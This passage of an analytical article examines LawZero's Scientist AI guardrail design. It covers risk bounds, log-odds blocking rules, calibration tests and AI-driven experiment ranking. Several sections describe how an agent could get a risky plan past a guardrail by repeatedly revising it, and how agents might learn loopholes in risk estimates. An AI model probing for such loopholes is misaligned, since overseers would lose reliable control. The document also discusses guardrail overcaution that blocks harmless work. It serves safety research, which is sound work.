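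*OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, shows what can happen after a guardrail blocks an action. Its guardrail is an ordinary language model with a special prompt, not a Predictor, but it works in the same loop. Before each action, the guardrail receives the user's instruction, the current state of the screen and the proposed action, and labels the action allowed, unrelated or unsafe. If the label is unrelated or unsafe, the agent gets a short explanation and proposes another action from the same state. In the dam example, the agent might propose a smaller opening.

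### What an average can hide

Suppose the system has two theories about the river. The first, with a posterior probability of 0.95, says the channel is clear, so opening the gate has a 0.001 chance of flooding houses. Under the second, with a posterior probability of 0.05, debris has narrowed the channel and the chance is 0.3. The average probability of flooding, weighted by the posterior, is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.3, or about 0.016, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.02 would allow the action. A more cautious rule might use the highest estimate from any theory with at least 5 percent of the posterior. That estimate is 0.3, so the guardrail would block the action.

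If the posterior is right, 0.016 is the correct estimate of the risk given everything the operators know. But the decision would change if the debris theory had 6.4 percent of the posterior instead of 5, because the average would then exceed 0.02. An error of that size would be easy to make, since a trained Predictor only approximates the posterior, and the posterior depends on a debatable prior.

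The cautious rule also has a weakness, because it ignores every theory below the cutoff. If the debris theory had a weight of 4 percent and made flooding certain, the average would be about 0.04 and the first guardrail would block the action. The cautious rule would estimate the risk at 0.001 and allow the action. A scaffold could apply both rules and block any action that fails either one.

### Two bounds on the true risk

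In 2024, Bengio and colleagues worked out when this kind of cautious estimate bounds the true risk, meaning the risk under the correct theory. They intended these bounds for the verification step of guaranteed-safe AI, a programme that seeks quantitative safety guarantees.

The first bound requires independent observations and the other conditions under which the correct theory's posterior converges to one. The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior probability by the chance of harm that theory predicts, then uses the chance of harm from the theory with the largest product as its estimate. For the dam, the products are 0.00095 and 0.015, so the estimate is 0.3. Once there is enough data, the true risk is never higher than this estimate.

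The proof relies on the correct theory having the highest posterior probability once there is enough independent data. Another theory can then have a larger product of posterior probability and predicted harm only if it predicts more harm.

The theorem does not give the amount of data needed, and with too little data the estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose the debris theory is correct but has a weight of only 0.05, while a rival with a weight of 0.8 predicts a 0.02 chance of flooding. The rival's weight times its predicted risk is 0.016, slightly more than the correct theory's 0.015, so the guardrail estimates the risk at 0.02 when it is really 0.3. How fast the correct theory overtakes its rivals depends on how much their predictions differ.

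The second bound holds even when observations are not independent, which matters for a guardrail because an agent's earlier actions affect what it observes later. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least a set fraction of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Its risk estimate is the highest chance of harm under any theory it has kept. If the fraction is less than δ times the correct theory's prior, there is at least a 1 − δ chance that the true risk never exceeds the estimate.

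The proof uses the reciprocal of the correct theory's posterior probability. When that theory generates the data, the reciprocal does not rise on average from one observation to the next. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a share that nobody can expect to profit from holding. The chance that the share ever reaches 1/δ times its starting price is at most δ, because otherwise an investor could make money on average by waiting to sell at that price. The correct theory's posterior is therefore unlikely ever to fall below δ times its prior, so it is likely to stay above the cutoff.

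A weaker version of this bound considers every theory but divides the largest product by δ times the correct theory's prior. With δ = 0.05 and a prior of 0.2, the dam's 0.015 becomes 1.5, which is useless as a bound because a probability can't exceed 1.

The stronger version also has a drawback, which grows as the correct theory's prior shrinks. With a cutoff of 5 percent and a prior of 0.5, the guarantee allows a failure rate of just over 10 percent. At the same cutoff, a prior of 0.05 or less gives no guarantee. In a Scientist AI, the prior would fall exponentially with the length of the theory. If it halved with each bit, a correct theory of only 100 bits would have a prior of about 10⁻³⁰, and the cutoff would have to be even lower to give any guarantee.

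With a cutoff that low, far-fetched theories can block almost anything. For example, a theory could match an accurate theory of the river except for predicting that opening this gate tonight will flood the town. If the exception takes 40 bits to describe, the new theory has about a trillionth of the original's weight, which is still far above the cutoff. It fits all the past data equally well, so more data of the same kind will not rule it out. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution among their open problems and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might reduce it. Another is finding the cautious theories efficiently, which they expect to be much harder than approximating the posterior.

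A low cutoff does have an advantage in the earlier example of the harm signal, where no data from working equipment could show whether the signal tracks actual harm or only recorded harm. With a low enough cutoff, the guardrail will very probably keep both theories for as long as the equipment works. It can then block the first attempt to tamper with the equipment, if tampering counts as harmful under the correct theory.

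### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the rules on a bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses between slot-machine arms with unknown payouts. Each of the ten arms had its own random combination of ten features. A hidden list determined which features paid out, and each reward included random noise. The agent began by treating all 1,024 possible lists as equally probable and updated their probabilities after each reward. If a reward exceeded a limit, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. The researchers set the limit near the average payout of the best arm, so the most profitable choices were also the most dangerous. Each episode lasted at most 25 steps, and they ran 10,000 episodes with several thresholds for blocking an action.

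| Source of the harm estimate | Result |
|---|---|
| The correct theory, which a real guardrail would not know | Almost no explosions at low thresholds, but many at a threshold of 0.1 |
| The average over theories | No explosions at low thresholds, frequent explosions at higher ones, and generally less reward than with the correct theory |
| The second bound, with a very low cutoff | Few explosions and little reward, because it blocked almost every action |
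| The second bound, with a middling cutoff | Similar to the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse |
| The second bound, with a cutoff near 1 | Frequent explosions, because it seldom blocked anything |
| The first bound | About as restrictive as the second bound with a very low cutoff |

The cautious rules therefore did not clearly outperform the simple average, even though conditions were close to ideal. The correct theory was always among the candidates, and there were few enough candidates to calculate with directly, neither of which would be true for a Scientist AI.

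A separate test, in which the agent chose arms at random and nothing exploded, measured how often the second bound's estimate was at least as high as the true risk. The formula guarantees a frequency of at least 1 minus 1,024 times the cutoff, so it guarantees nothing for cutoffs above about 0.001. At higher cutoffs, the measured frequency was much higher than this minimum. But for actions with a true risk of 50 percent, the estimate was usually too low when the cutoff was high. The high overall frequency came from less dangerous actions, where underestimates matter less.

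Later papers explore related kinds of caution. *Learning When Not to Learn* considers an agent that can do irreparable damage with one bad action, but can abstain in any round for a reward of zero. The agent has no mentor to ask, so it can't use the remedy for overcaution that Bengio and colleagues suggested. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) describes a method that changes an agent's behaviour only if the change is a certified improvement under every plausible model of the world. This is close to the cautious rule for the dam, since one pessimistic model can block a change.

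### Measuring the rise in log-odds

The 2026 design no longer searches for a cautious theory. Bengio and colleagues take the Predictor's own probabilities of harm with and without the answer, convert them to log-odds, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and withhold the answer if

log-odds(harm if released) − log-odds(harm if withheld) ≥ α

The designers choose α and should set it low enough to allow for errors in the estimates. With α = 1, the guardrail blocks any action that multiplies the odds of harm by about 2.7 or more.

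| Risk if withheld | Risk if released | Rise in log-odds | Decision with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 1.10 | Block |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.44 | Allow |

For an ordinary harm, this seems the wrong way round. The second answer adds 0.1 to the probability of harm, 50 times as much as the first. If the risk started at 0.30, the rule would allow an answer that raised it to 0.53.

The log-odds rule makes more sense for catastrophes, whose background risk should be tiny. A guardrail that allowed any increase in probability of less than 0.01 could let one answer raise the risk of a catastrophe from one in a million to nearly one in 100. With α = 1, the log-odds rule would cap the risk at about 2.7 in a million. Designers who care about both kinds of harm could set two limits, one on the rise in log-odds and one on the rise in probability.

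For rare harms, the new rule also restores some of the caution lost by averaging. If the risk of flooding is 0.001 with the dam's gate shut, opening the gate raises the average risk to 0.016. The fixed threshold of 0.02 allowed this, but the new rule would block it because the log-odds rise by about 2.8.

### Small risks that add up

A guardrail that judges one answer at a time can approve a long series of answers that is dangerous as a whole. Suppose each of 1,000 answers raises the log-odds of a catastrophe by 0.01, and the effects add up. Each increase is far below a threshold of 1, but the answers together raise the log-odds by 10, which turns a risk of one in a million into a risk of about 2 percent.

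Far fewer answers are needed when each one raises the risk by more. Seven answers that each raise the log-odds by 0.9 would all pass, and together they would raise a risk of 0.001 to about 0.35. The effects of earlier answers become part of the background for each new comparison, so the guardrail allows larger absolute increases in risk as the situation becomes more dangerous.

The limit in the safety theorem of Bengio and colleagues therefore covers a whole deployment. They acknowledge that the rule for single answers does not ensure that the system stays within this limit, and say that developers must check or assume that a guardrail would stay within it, even if it used the ideal posterior. Developers could use a risk budget, which divides the limit among answers. If a deployment may at most double the odds of harm, the limit is log 2, or about 0.69, and each of 1,000 answers can use about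 0.0007. With a background risk of one in a million, the Predictor would have to detect an increase of about seven in ten billion. This would be difficult because calibration on such rare harms is hard to check. Once the budget ran out, the scaffold would have to refuse any answer that added risk.

The combined risk of several answers is also not always the sum of their separate risks. Two answers that reveal the same warning sign may do little more harm than one, while two instructions that are harmless separately may be dangerous together. The guardrail can detect a dangerous combination when it evaluates the second instruction, but only if it has a record of the first. The Predictor has no memory between questions, so the scaffold must supply that record. This is harder if the two instructions went to different users who later share them with each other.

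### When refusing does harm

Now suppose a storm is filling the reservoir. If the gate stays shut, there is a 40 percent chance that water will spill over the dam and flood the town. Opening the gate reduces the chance to 5 percent. A fixed threshold of 2 percent would block the opening and leave the town facing eight times the risk. The log-odds rule would compare the two options and allow the gate to open, because that lowers the risk.

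That comparison depends on what happens after a refusal. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is the conservative choice and leads to inaction. They say other situations need a separate analysis, and a guardrail on an agent needs a safe default action to fall back on. For some tasks, the safe default changes as the work proceeds. If the agent has closed an upstream gate and the guardrail then stops it from opening a downstream one, the reservoir may be in a worse state than when the agent started. The scaffold would need to check the whole plan, or at least confirm that each step leaves a safe place to stop.

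Sometimes every option exceeds the threshold. In the bandit experiment, the episode ended when the guardrail rejected all ten arms. But operators of a dam in a storm must still choose an option, so the scaffold needs a rule for choosing the least harmful one or a person who can decide in time.

### Deciding what counts as harm

The designers have to specify the harm, which they can do in ordinary language. Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition able to withstand optimisation pressure would "arguably already solve the alignment problem", but they argue that the definition need not be perfect because it affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis. A poor definition would not give the Predictor a goal, and people could reword it, but it would still leave gaps in the protection. For example, a guardrail that checks only for flooded houses would let the agent flood farmland or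 leave the river dry.

Even a complete list of bad outcomes doesn't define what it means for an action to cause one. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) distinguishes two accounts. On the causal account, a decision harms someone if it is a cause of the harm. On the counterfactual account, it harms someone if that person would have been better off without it. Suppose two dams open their gates on the same night, and either release alone would have flooded the town. Both decisions harmed the residents on the causal account, but neither did on the counterfactual account, because the other release would have flooded the town anyway.

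The log-odds rule is closer to the counterfactual account, because it counts only the harm an action adds. If each dam's Predictor assigns a probability near 1 to the other gate opening, neither guardrail will detect much added risk, and both may allow the flood. The same could happen with dangerous information that several AI systems are each likely to reveal. Bengio and colleagues leave the safety of several interacting Predictors to future work.

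### The cost of blocking too much

Even if a guardrail is fairly accurate, most of the actions it blocks may be harmless. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, one of which is harmful, and the guardrail blocks 99 percent of harmful actions and 1 percent of harmless ones. On an average day, it will block about 100 harmless actions along with the harmful one. Staff who review the blocks will find that about 99 in 100 were unnecessary, and may start approving blocked actions without looking closely.

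The problem arises partly because the log-odds rule ignores benefits. A 1.6 percent chance of flooding might be acceptable if opening the gate relieves a drought, but not if the opening is only a test. *AI Safety* proposes that the guardrail estimate benefits and uncertainty as well as harm, which would let people set different thresholds for different purposes. Counting benefits would also give an agent's developer an incentive to overstate them.

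*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) analyses the trade-off between blocking harmless actions and missing harmful ones. If the agent's proposals do not depend on the guardrail's decisions, a classic statistical result gives the fewest misses possible for any rate of false blocks. Designers can also use a limited sample of past actions to set a threshold with a guarantee against misses. The guardrail may meet this guarantee by blocking everything, so the guarantee is little evidence that the guardrail is useful.

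Ray also shows that the trade-off can change once the guardrail is in use, because blocking an action affects what the agent proposes next. Tests on recorded actions may therefore be misleading. The feedback in *OSGuard* is meant to change the agent's next proposal, which helps if the new plan is safer. But the agent may instead find an equally dangerous plan that the guardrail misjudges.

An agent can get a risky plan approved without intending to deceive. Suppose every version of a plan has a true risk of 5 percent, but errors in the Predictor give each version an independent 1 percent chance of passing the guardrail. An agent that keeps revising its plan has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one version approved within 100 attempts. Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem how to ensure that an agent has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimate.

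One response is to make the Predictor at least as capable as the agent, but *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) asks why anyone would then use the untrusted agent. A partial answer is that checking a plan for a particular harm may take much less work than finding a good plan. The scaffold could also limit attempts. A limit of five would reduce the chance of approval in this example to about 5 percent, though it would stop some agents before they found a safe plan.

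## Testing whether the probabilities can be trusted

A guardrail that blocks actions above a 2 percent risk gives little protection if events the Predictor puts at 1 percent happen 10 percent of the time. People usually check a forecaster by comparing many of its forecasts with what happened. For example, a fruit grower might track three frost forecasters over 200 nights, 60 of which bring frost.

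| Forecaster | Forecasts | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-rate | 30% every night | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| Informed | 90% on 50 nights (45 with frost), 10% on the other 150 (15 with frost) | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Overconfident | 99% on the same 50 nights, 1% on the other 150 | 0.098 | 0.47 |

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if frost came and 0 if it didn't. The *logarithmic score* is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Both scores are strictly proper, and lower is better.

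A *calibration curve* groups forecasts by their stated probability and plots how often the event happened in each group. If the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. The informed forecaster has two points there, at 10 and 90 percent. The overconfident forecaster has points well off the diagonal, because frost came on 10 percent of the nights when it gave a 1 percent chance. A grower who used those forecasts and covered the trees only when the stated risk exceeded 2 percent would have left them bare on 15 frosty nights. The overconfident forecaster's Brier score is only slightly worse than the informed forecaster's, but its logarithmic score is 44 percent worse.

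The base-rate forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, with a single point at 30 percent, but its forecasts never help the grower decide which nights to cover the trees. A formula that Allan Murphy published in 1973, which *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses to analyse AI forecasts, separates the two qualities:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

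Uncertainty is 0.21 here and depends only on how common frost is. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate frosty nights from the rest. It is 0 for the base-rate forecaster and 0.12 for the other two. Reliability is the penalty for poor calibration. It is 0.008 for the overconfident forecaster and 0 for the other two.

A low Brier score may mean only that the questions were easy, which is why *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compares models with the base rate. The problem is worse for a guardrail, because harmful actions are rare. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, a guardrail that gives every action a 0.01 percent chance of being harmful has perfect calibration and a Brier score of about 0.0001. But because every action gets the same probability, the guardrail can only allow all of them or block all of them.

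### Epistemic caution

Bengio and colleagues also want the Predictor to be *epistemically cautious*, meaning that it is rarely near-certain when the ideal posterior is not. For a given tolerance ρ, the Predictor fails on a question if it gives a probability below ρ/2 when the posterior is above ρ, or above 1 − ρ/2 when the posterior is below 1 − ρ. With ρ = 0.02, an answer of 0.5 percent is a failure if the posterior is 4 percent. The Predictor is epistemically cautious if, for every ρ, the share of failures among the questions people ask falls to zero as training continues.

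In the two-line proof, every failure requires an error of more than ρ/2, so failures disappear once errors that large do. But the result depends on Bengio and colleagues' assumption that these errors disappear.

A Predictor that answers 50 percent to every question never fails, so a cautious Predictor isn't necessarily useful. The choice of ρ also matters a great deal after a finite amount of training. With ρ = 0.02, a Predictor could estimate a 1.5 percent risk as one in a million without failing. To protect against catastrophes, ρ would have to be about as small as the risk threshold.

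Nobody can check epistemic caution directly on realistic questions, because the ideal posterior is unknown. Comparing the Predictor's answers with real outcomes can miss failures. Suppose the Predictor answers 0.5 percent to 1,000 questions, and the posterior is 4.1 percent for 100 of them and 0.1 percent for the rest. If the posterior is right on average, about five of the events will happen, and the calibration curve will look perfect. Yet with ρ = 0.02, the Predictor fails to be epistemically cautious on the 100 questions with the higher posterior, which may be the ones about dangerous actions.

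### How well current systems forecast

The best AI forecasting systems of 2026 are about as accurate as expert human forecasters on questions about public events. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments between AI bots and its Pro Forecasters, whom it selects for their track records. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that a team of the ten best bots scored −0.26 points per question against ten Pros, a difference well within chance (p = 0.935). For a yes-or-no question that resolves yes, Metaculus defines this score as 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability to the Pros'. A score of −0.26 therefore corresponds to giving the actual outcome about 0.3 percent less probability than the Pros did. In the second quarter of 2025, the score was −20.03, which corresponds to about 18 percent less.

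Individual bots did worse than the team, and four Pros beat each of them. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so parity holds only for a well-chosen group. These tournaments are also too small to detect modest differences. The spring 2026 round had 99 shared questions, and Metaculus gives a 95 percent confidence interval of −4.87 to 2.37 for the bots' score.

ForecastBench, a benchmark that mixes questions from prediction markets with questions generated from data series, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The superforecasters' predictions date from 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical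 adjustment for differences between the questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that improving AI systems are being compared with a fixed human baseline.

It is also unclear what the market half of the benchmark measures, because forecasters receive the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by August had done worse than that price, and that none had beaten it after adjusting for the number of comparisons. A program that copied the price would have outscored most of them without making any forecast of its own. The price is hard to beat, since *Foresight Arena* (2026) estimates that even a skilled forecaster can improve on a busy market by only about 0.01 to 0.03 Brier points.

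The tournaments make it more plausible that a Predictor could become accurate enough to be useful. But the bots search the web, combine several models and run on systems trained in the usual way, so their success is not evidence that a Predictor trained without rewards for outcomes would do as well.

A guardrail also has to estimate what would happen *if* an agent carried out an action, which is harder than predicting what will happen, the task in most tournament questions. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that a test about a year earlier found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Experts told Alexander in November that the systems had probably still not caught up with top superforecasters on conditional questions.

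Causal forecasts are difficult to score because only one of the possible actions takes place. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are addressing this with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on many times. The same method would suit a Predictor, whose guardrail relies on questions about interventions, though a game is much simpler than the world an agent acts in.

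Forecasters also do badly on AI itself, the field in which a guardrail would be used. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, that year. Alexander counts this as a miss. A single miss would not show poor calibration, since events given a 5 percent chance should happen one time in 20, but Alexander reports that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

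### Calibration before and after reinforcement learning

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) summarises research showing that models trained only to predict text generally give well-calibrated probabilities for the next word, and that later training, such as reinforcement learning, makes their calibration significantly worse. One cause is that reward models, the networks that grade answers during reinforcement learning, often give higher scores to confident answers, whether or not they are right.

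This supports LawZero's decision to train the Predictor on a fixed dataset instead of on people's approval. The support is limited because a model can be very well calibrated about which word comes next in a document without being calibrated at all about whether the document is true.

Reinforcement learning can also repair calibration if the reward depends on how well calibrated the model is. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) trained a model with a reward for justified confidence and a penalty for confident mistakes. Its rate of confident errors fell more than tenfold, with no loss of reasoning accuracy, and most of its remaining errors came with low stated confidence. However, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models kept using only a few confidence values throughout this kind of training. An extra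 round of fine-tuning beforehand reduced the problem and improved calibration for all five reinforcement learning methods tested, across 16 benchmarks. Since developers can train an agent to be well calibrated, good calibration does not prove that a system lacks goals.

A model's stated confidence may also be less reliable than the information in its internal activity. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy in the models' internal activity, but the confidence they stated corresponded to an almost unrelated direction in that activity (cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 means the same direction). Adjusting the stated confidence to match the internal signal greatly reduced calibration error. The Predictor might avoid this gap because training would score the probability it outputs, not a sentence about its confidence.

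Unfamiliar questions are a more serious concern for a guardrail, because an agent may propose something nobody has tried before. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, cites evidence that models' self-assessment gets worse on questions that differ from those they trained on, even if it was informative on familiar ones. Developers can correct a model's probabilities using a separate set of questions with known answers, but a correction fitted to familiar questions may also fail on new ones.

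### Harms too rare to count

Even on familiar questions, testing a small risk takes a very large number of trials. If each trial fails with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out a risk of *p* or more with 95 percent confidence, this chance must be below 5 percent, which takes about 3/*p* trials without a failure.

| Risk to rule out | Trials needed without a failure |
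|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million |

A single failure raises the number of trials needed to show that a risk is below 1 in 1,000 from about 3,000 to about 4,700. The trials must also resemble real use. A guardrail that blocks 3,000 harmful proposals from one agent may still fail against a more capable agent that looks for loopholes.

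Repeated trials can't be used to check probabilities of catastrophes, because nobody can release thousands of pathogens to see how many cause a pandemic. Scores on ordinary questions are no substitute for these trials. If the real risk of a disaster is 1 in 1,000 and a Predictor estimates it at one in a million, its expected Brier score on that question is worse by only about 0.000001. Its expected logarithmic score is worse by about 0.006, a much larger difference but still easy to miss in an average over thousands of questions.

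Testers can sometimes break a catastrophe into steps and test each one separately. Suppose it can happen only if three safeguards all fail. If each safeguard passes 299 trials without a failure, that would suggest each fails at most about 1 time in 100, and multiplying the three risks gives a combined risk of at most about one in a million. This takes fewer than 900 trials, while testing for the combined failure directly would take about three million. But the multiplication assumes the safeguards fail independently. If the same blind spot in the Predictor disables all three, the combined risk could be close to 1 in 100.

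### Tests of the assumptions

Because outcomes cannot show whether the probabilities can be trusted, Bengio and colleagues propose testing the assumptions behind their argument. One test uses *minimal pairs*, questions that differ only in whether they ask about the world or about what someone said. A tester might ask for the probability that a bridge's main cable has corroded, then for the probability that the builder's inspector reported corrosion. If the inspector has a reason to hide the damage, sensible answers might be 40 percent and 3 percent. A Predictor that answered 3 percent to both would probably be treating the question about the cable as a question about the report. Bengio and colleagues particularly want such tests in subjects where the training data contain few plain statements of fact.

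Other tests check whether the AI's probabilities are consistent with each other. Paraphrases and translations of a statement should get the same probability, and the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 100 percent. "The main cable has corroded" should never get a higher probability than "at least one cable has corroded".

These checks can show a minimum distance between the Predictor's answers and the ideal posterior, even though nobody knows what the posterior is. If the Predictor gives 40 percent to one wording of a statement and 70 percent to an equivalent one, at least one answer must be wrong by 15 percentage points or more. If it gives 40 percent to a statement and 70 percent to its negation, at least one must be wrong by 5 points or more. However, the checks put no upper limit on the error. A Predictor that gives 3 percent to every wording of a statement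 and 97 percent to every wording of its negation passes them all, even if the posterior for the statement is 60 percent. Because training also penalises inconsistency, testers need statements that were not used in training.

The last proposal is to search for dangerous Predictors, because the safety theorem is reassuring only if they are rare among networks with similar loss. Researchers would train many networks from different random starting weights, group them by loss and search each group for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare. To test whether training accidentally favours dangerous networks, researchers could also check whether gradient size predicts which networks in a group are dangerous.

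Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such searches can refute the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare but cannot establish it on their own. Likewise, failing the wording or consistency tests would count against the safety argument, but passing them would not establish it. If 300 training runs produced no dangerous Predictor, and the search would have recognised one, the result would support an upper limit of about 1 percent on the chance that a training run produces one, which is far above the 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ in the chatbot example.

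Recognising a dangerous Predictor is difficult because the theorem defines danger by the harm the ideal posterior forecasts. Researchers would have to use a substitute, such as a small simulated world where they can calculate the posterior exactly. They could do hundreds of training runs there, but a developer building a Predictor the size of today's leading models would probably have only a few to examine.

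## Hypotheses and experiments without a goal-seeking system

Besides being used to block dangerous actions, trustworthy probabilities could help scientists choose experiments. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues argued that turning predictions into experimental designs removes the need for reinforcement learning agents in scientific discovery.

### How much an experiment would teach

Suppose a beekeeper's colonies are dying, and pesticide and mites are equally likely causes. Entropy measures this uncertainty in bits. It is 1 bit when two theories are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. For a probability *p*, the formula is

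H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

The beekeeper could move a hive away from the sprayed fields. The hive would then have a 0.9 chance of surviving the month if pesticide is the cause and a 0.1 chance if mites are. If it survives, the probability of pesticide rises to 0.9, and if it dies, that probability falls to 0.1. Either way, the uncertainty, or entropy, drops from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, a reduction of 0.53 bits. The *expected information gain* of an experiment is this reduction averaged over the possible results.

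The beekeeper would learn much less from feeding the bees sugar syrup. If a fed hive has a 0.6 chance of surviving under the pesticide theory and 0.5 under the mite theory, the expected information gain is 0.007 bits. The beekeeper would need at least 73 syrup trials to learn as much as from moving one hive.

The same number comes from a second formula, which needs only the predicted results:

gain = H(result) − average over theories of H(result | theory)

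For the moved hive, this is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53. Subtracting the second term stops random noise from looking informative. A trial with 50/50 odds under both theories has one bit of uncertainty about its result, but its gain is zero.

The calculation covers only the theories under consideration. If a virus is killing the bees but nobody has proposed that explanation, a virus test will score zero whenever the pesticide and mite theories predict the same result. Even the most informative trial can also be useless, as it would be if the beekeeper were going to move every hive whatever the cause.

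### The proposed research cycle

In the current design, the Explainer would suggest theories, and the Predictor would estimate how probable each theory is and what each experiment would show if that theory were true. The scaffold would then calculate each experiment's expected information gain and rank the experiments. People would choose which ones to run and carry them out, and the results would become context for the next question or data for a later training run. The guardrail also has to check the list, because information gain doesn't measure harm. For example, spraying every hive in the valley might be an excellent way to find out whether the pesticide kills bees, but it could wipe out the valley's colonies.

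Ranking works when there are few enough experiments to list. For larger problems, Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 to train an experiment generator as a GFlowNet, so that it more often suggests experiments that are expected to provide more information. A second network would learn from simulated examples to estimate this information gain. For each example, the system picks an experiment, draws a theory from the posterior and then draws a result from that theory's predictions. The training target is the logarithm of the ratio of the result's probability under that theory to its overall probability.

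Suppose the system draws the pesticide theory and simulates moving a hive. If the hive survives, the target is log₂(0.9/0.5), or 0.85. If it dies, the target is log₂(0.1/0.5), or −2.32. The hive survives nine times in ten, so the targets average 0.53, the expected gain. The network learns this average and can then estimate the gain of a new experiment without simulating it many times.

Errors in the Predictor could seriously distort the ranking. Suppose it gives a trial a 10 percent chance of success under each theory, but estimates the overall chance at 30 percent when queried directly. The second formula then gives a gain of 0.41 bits, even though the trial can't distinguish the theories. The scaffold can avoid this error by calculating the overall probability from the estimates under each theory. *Latent Coherence* (2026), which examines whether ordinary frontier models have this kind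 of consistency, cites earlier findings that language models violate even simpler rules of probability. A developer who used an existing model for experimental design would need to check for such inconsistencies.

### Results from laboratories and simulations

Nobody has run the whole cycle with a Scientist AI, but researchers have tested parts of it with much narrower systems. In *Active machine learning-driven experimentation to determine compound effects on protein patterns* (2016), a program controlled laboratory robots and an automated microscope. It did 29 percent of the possible experiments and learned from them how 48 compounds affected the location of 48 proteins in cells.

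The most relevant recent case is a cancer drug screen. *A Bayesian active learning platform for scalable combination drug screens* (Tosh, Tec and colleagues, 2025) describes BATCHIE, a system that chooses each batch of experiments to be as informative as possible given the earlier results. The team used it to test pairs of drugs from a library of 206 on childhood cancer cells. After running 4 percent of the 1.4 million possible experiments, they had a model that could accurately predict how untested combinations would perform. Follow-up experiments confirmed that its top combinations worked against cells from Ewing sarcoma, a cancer of bone and soft tissue.

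This is good evidence that choosing experiments by information gain can save a great deal of laboratory work. However, BATCHIE's theories are settings of a statistical model of how drugs affect cells. A Scientist AI would have to compare theories written in ordinary language, whose predictions are much harder to work out.

There is less evidence for GFlowNets in this role. In *Why Pool When You Can Flow?*, Zhang, Pandey and colleagues (2025) trained one to propose informative molecules for a model that predicts which molecules bind to JAK2, a protein involved in some blood disorders. The standard method calculates the information gain of every molecule in a library. With that method, the model reached a peak F1 score of 0.32 after 12.2 million calculations, while with the GFlowNet it reached 0.30 after about 1.7 million. (An F1 score of 1 would mean finding every binding molecule with no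 false alarms, so the model was not very accurate in either case.) For a library of 50 million molecules, the researchers estimate that the GFlowNet would be 2.5 times faster. All the results came from a docking simulation, not laboratory tests.

Most GFlowNets in chemistry are used to find molecules that seem promising rather than informative experiments. *Synthesizable Molecular Generation via Soft-constrained GFlowNets with Rich Chemical Priors* (2026) reports an average predicted score of 1.009 against the enzyme sEH, compared with 0.907 and 0.790 for two earlier GFlowNets. The new model's molecules were slightly less varied. In materials science, *Generative Models for Crystalline Materials* describes Crystal-GFN, which builds a crystal by choosing its symmetry, then its composition, then its dimensions. A predictive model scores the result.

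These methods can require too many evaluations for real experiments. *Generative Molecular Design with Steerable and Granular Synthesizability Control* (2025) notes that earlier GFlowNet studies evaluated 100,000 to 300,000 molecules, which would be impossible with a slow simulation. Laboratory tests usually take even longer than such simulations.

A reinforcement learning system has produced a stronger laboratory result than any of these GFlowNets. In *SyntheMol-RL*, Swanson, Liu and colleagues (2026) searched 46 billion compounds for antibiotics against *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of serious infections. They made 79 of the compounds the system suggested, and 13 were potent in laboratory tests. One stopped a drug-resistant strain from growing in infected wounds in mice. An earlier version of the system based on tree search produced no potent compounds, and screening an existing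 library produced two.

SyntheMol-RL is much narrower than the general-purpose agents that worry Bengio and colleagues. Its reward came from fixed models of antibacterial activity and solubility, it could only combine known chemical building blocks, and people made and tested the compounds. Those limits made it safe even though it used reinforcement learning. In drug design, how narrow a system is may therefore matter more for safety than whether it uses a GFlowNet or a reward-maximising search.

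### Whether ranking experiments is already a goal

LawZero's texts seem inconsistent on whether a Scientist AI should look for new evidence. The 2025 proposal presents experimental design as a main use of the system. But in March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues wrote that the system does not desire understanding beyond what it can deduce from past data and has "no drive to resolve uncertainty through intervention in the world".

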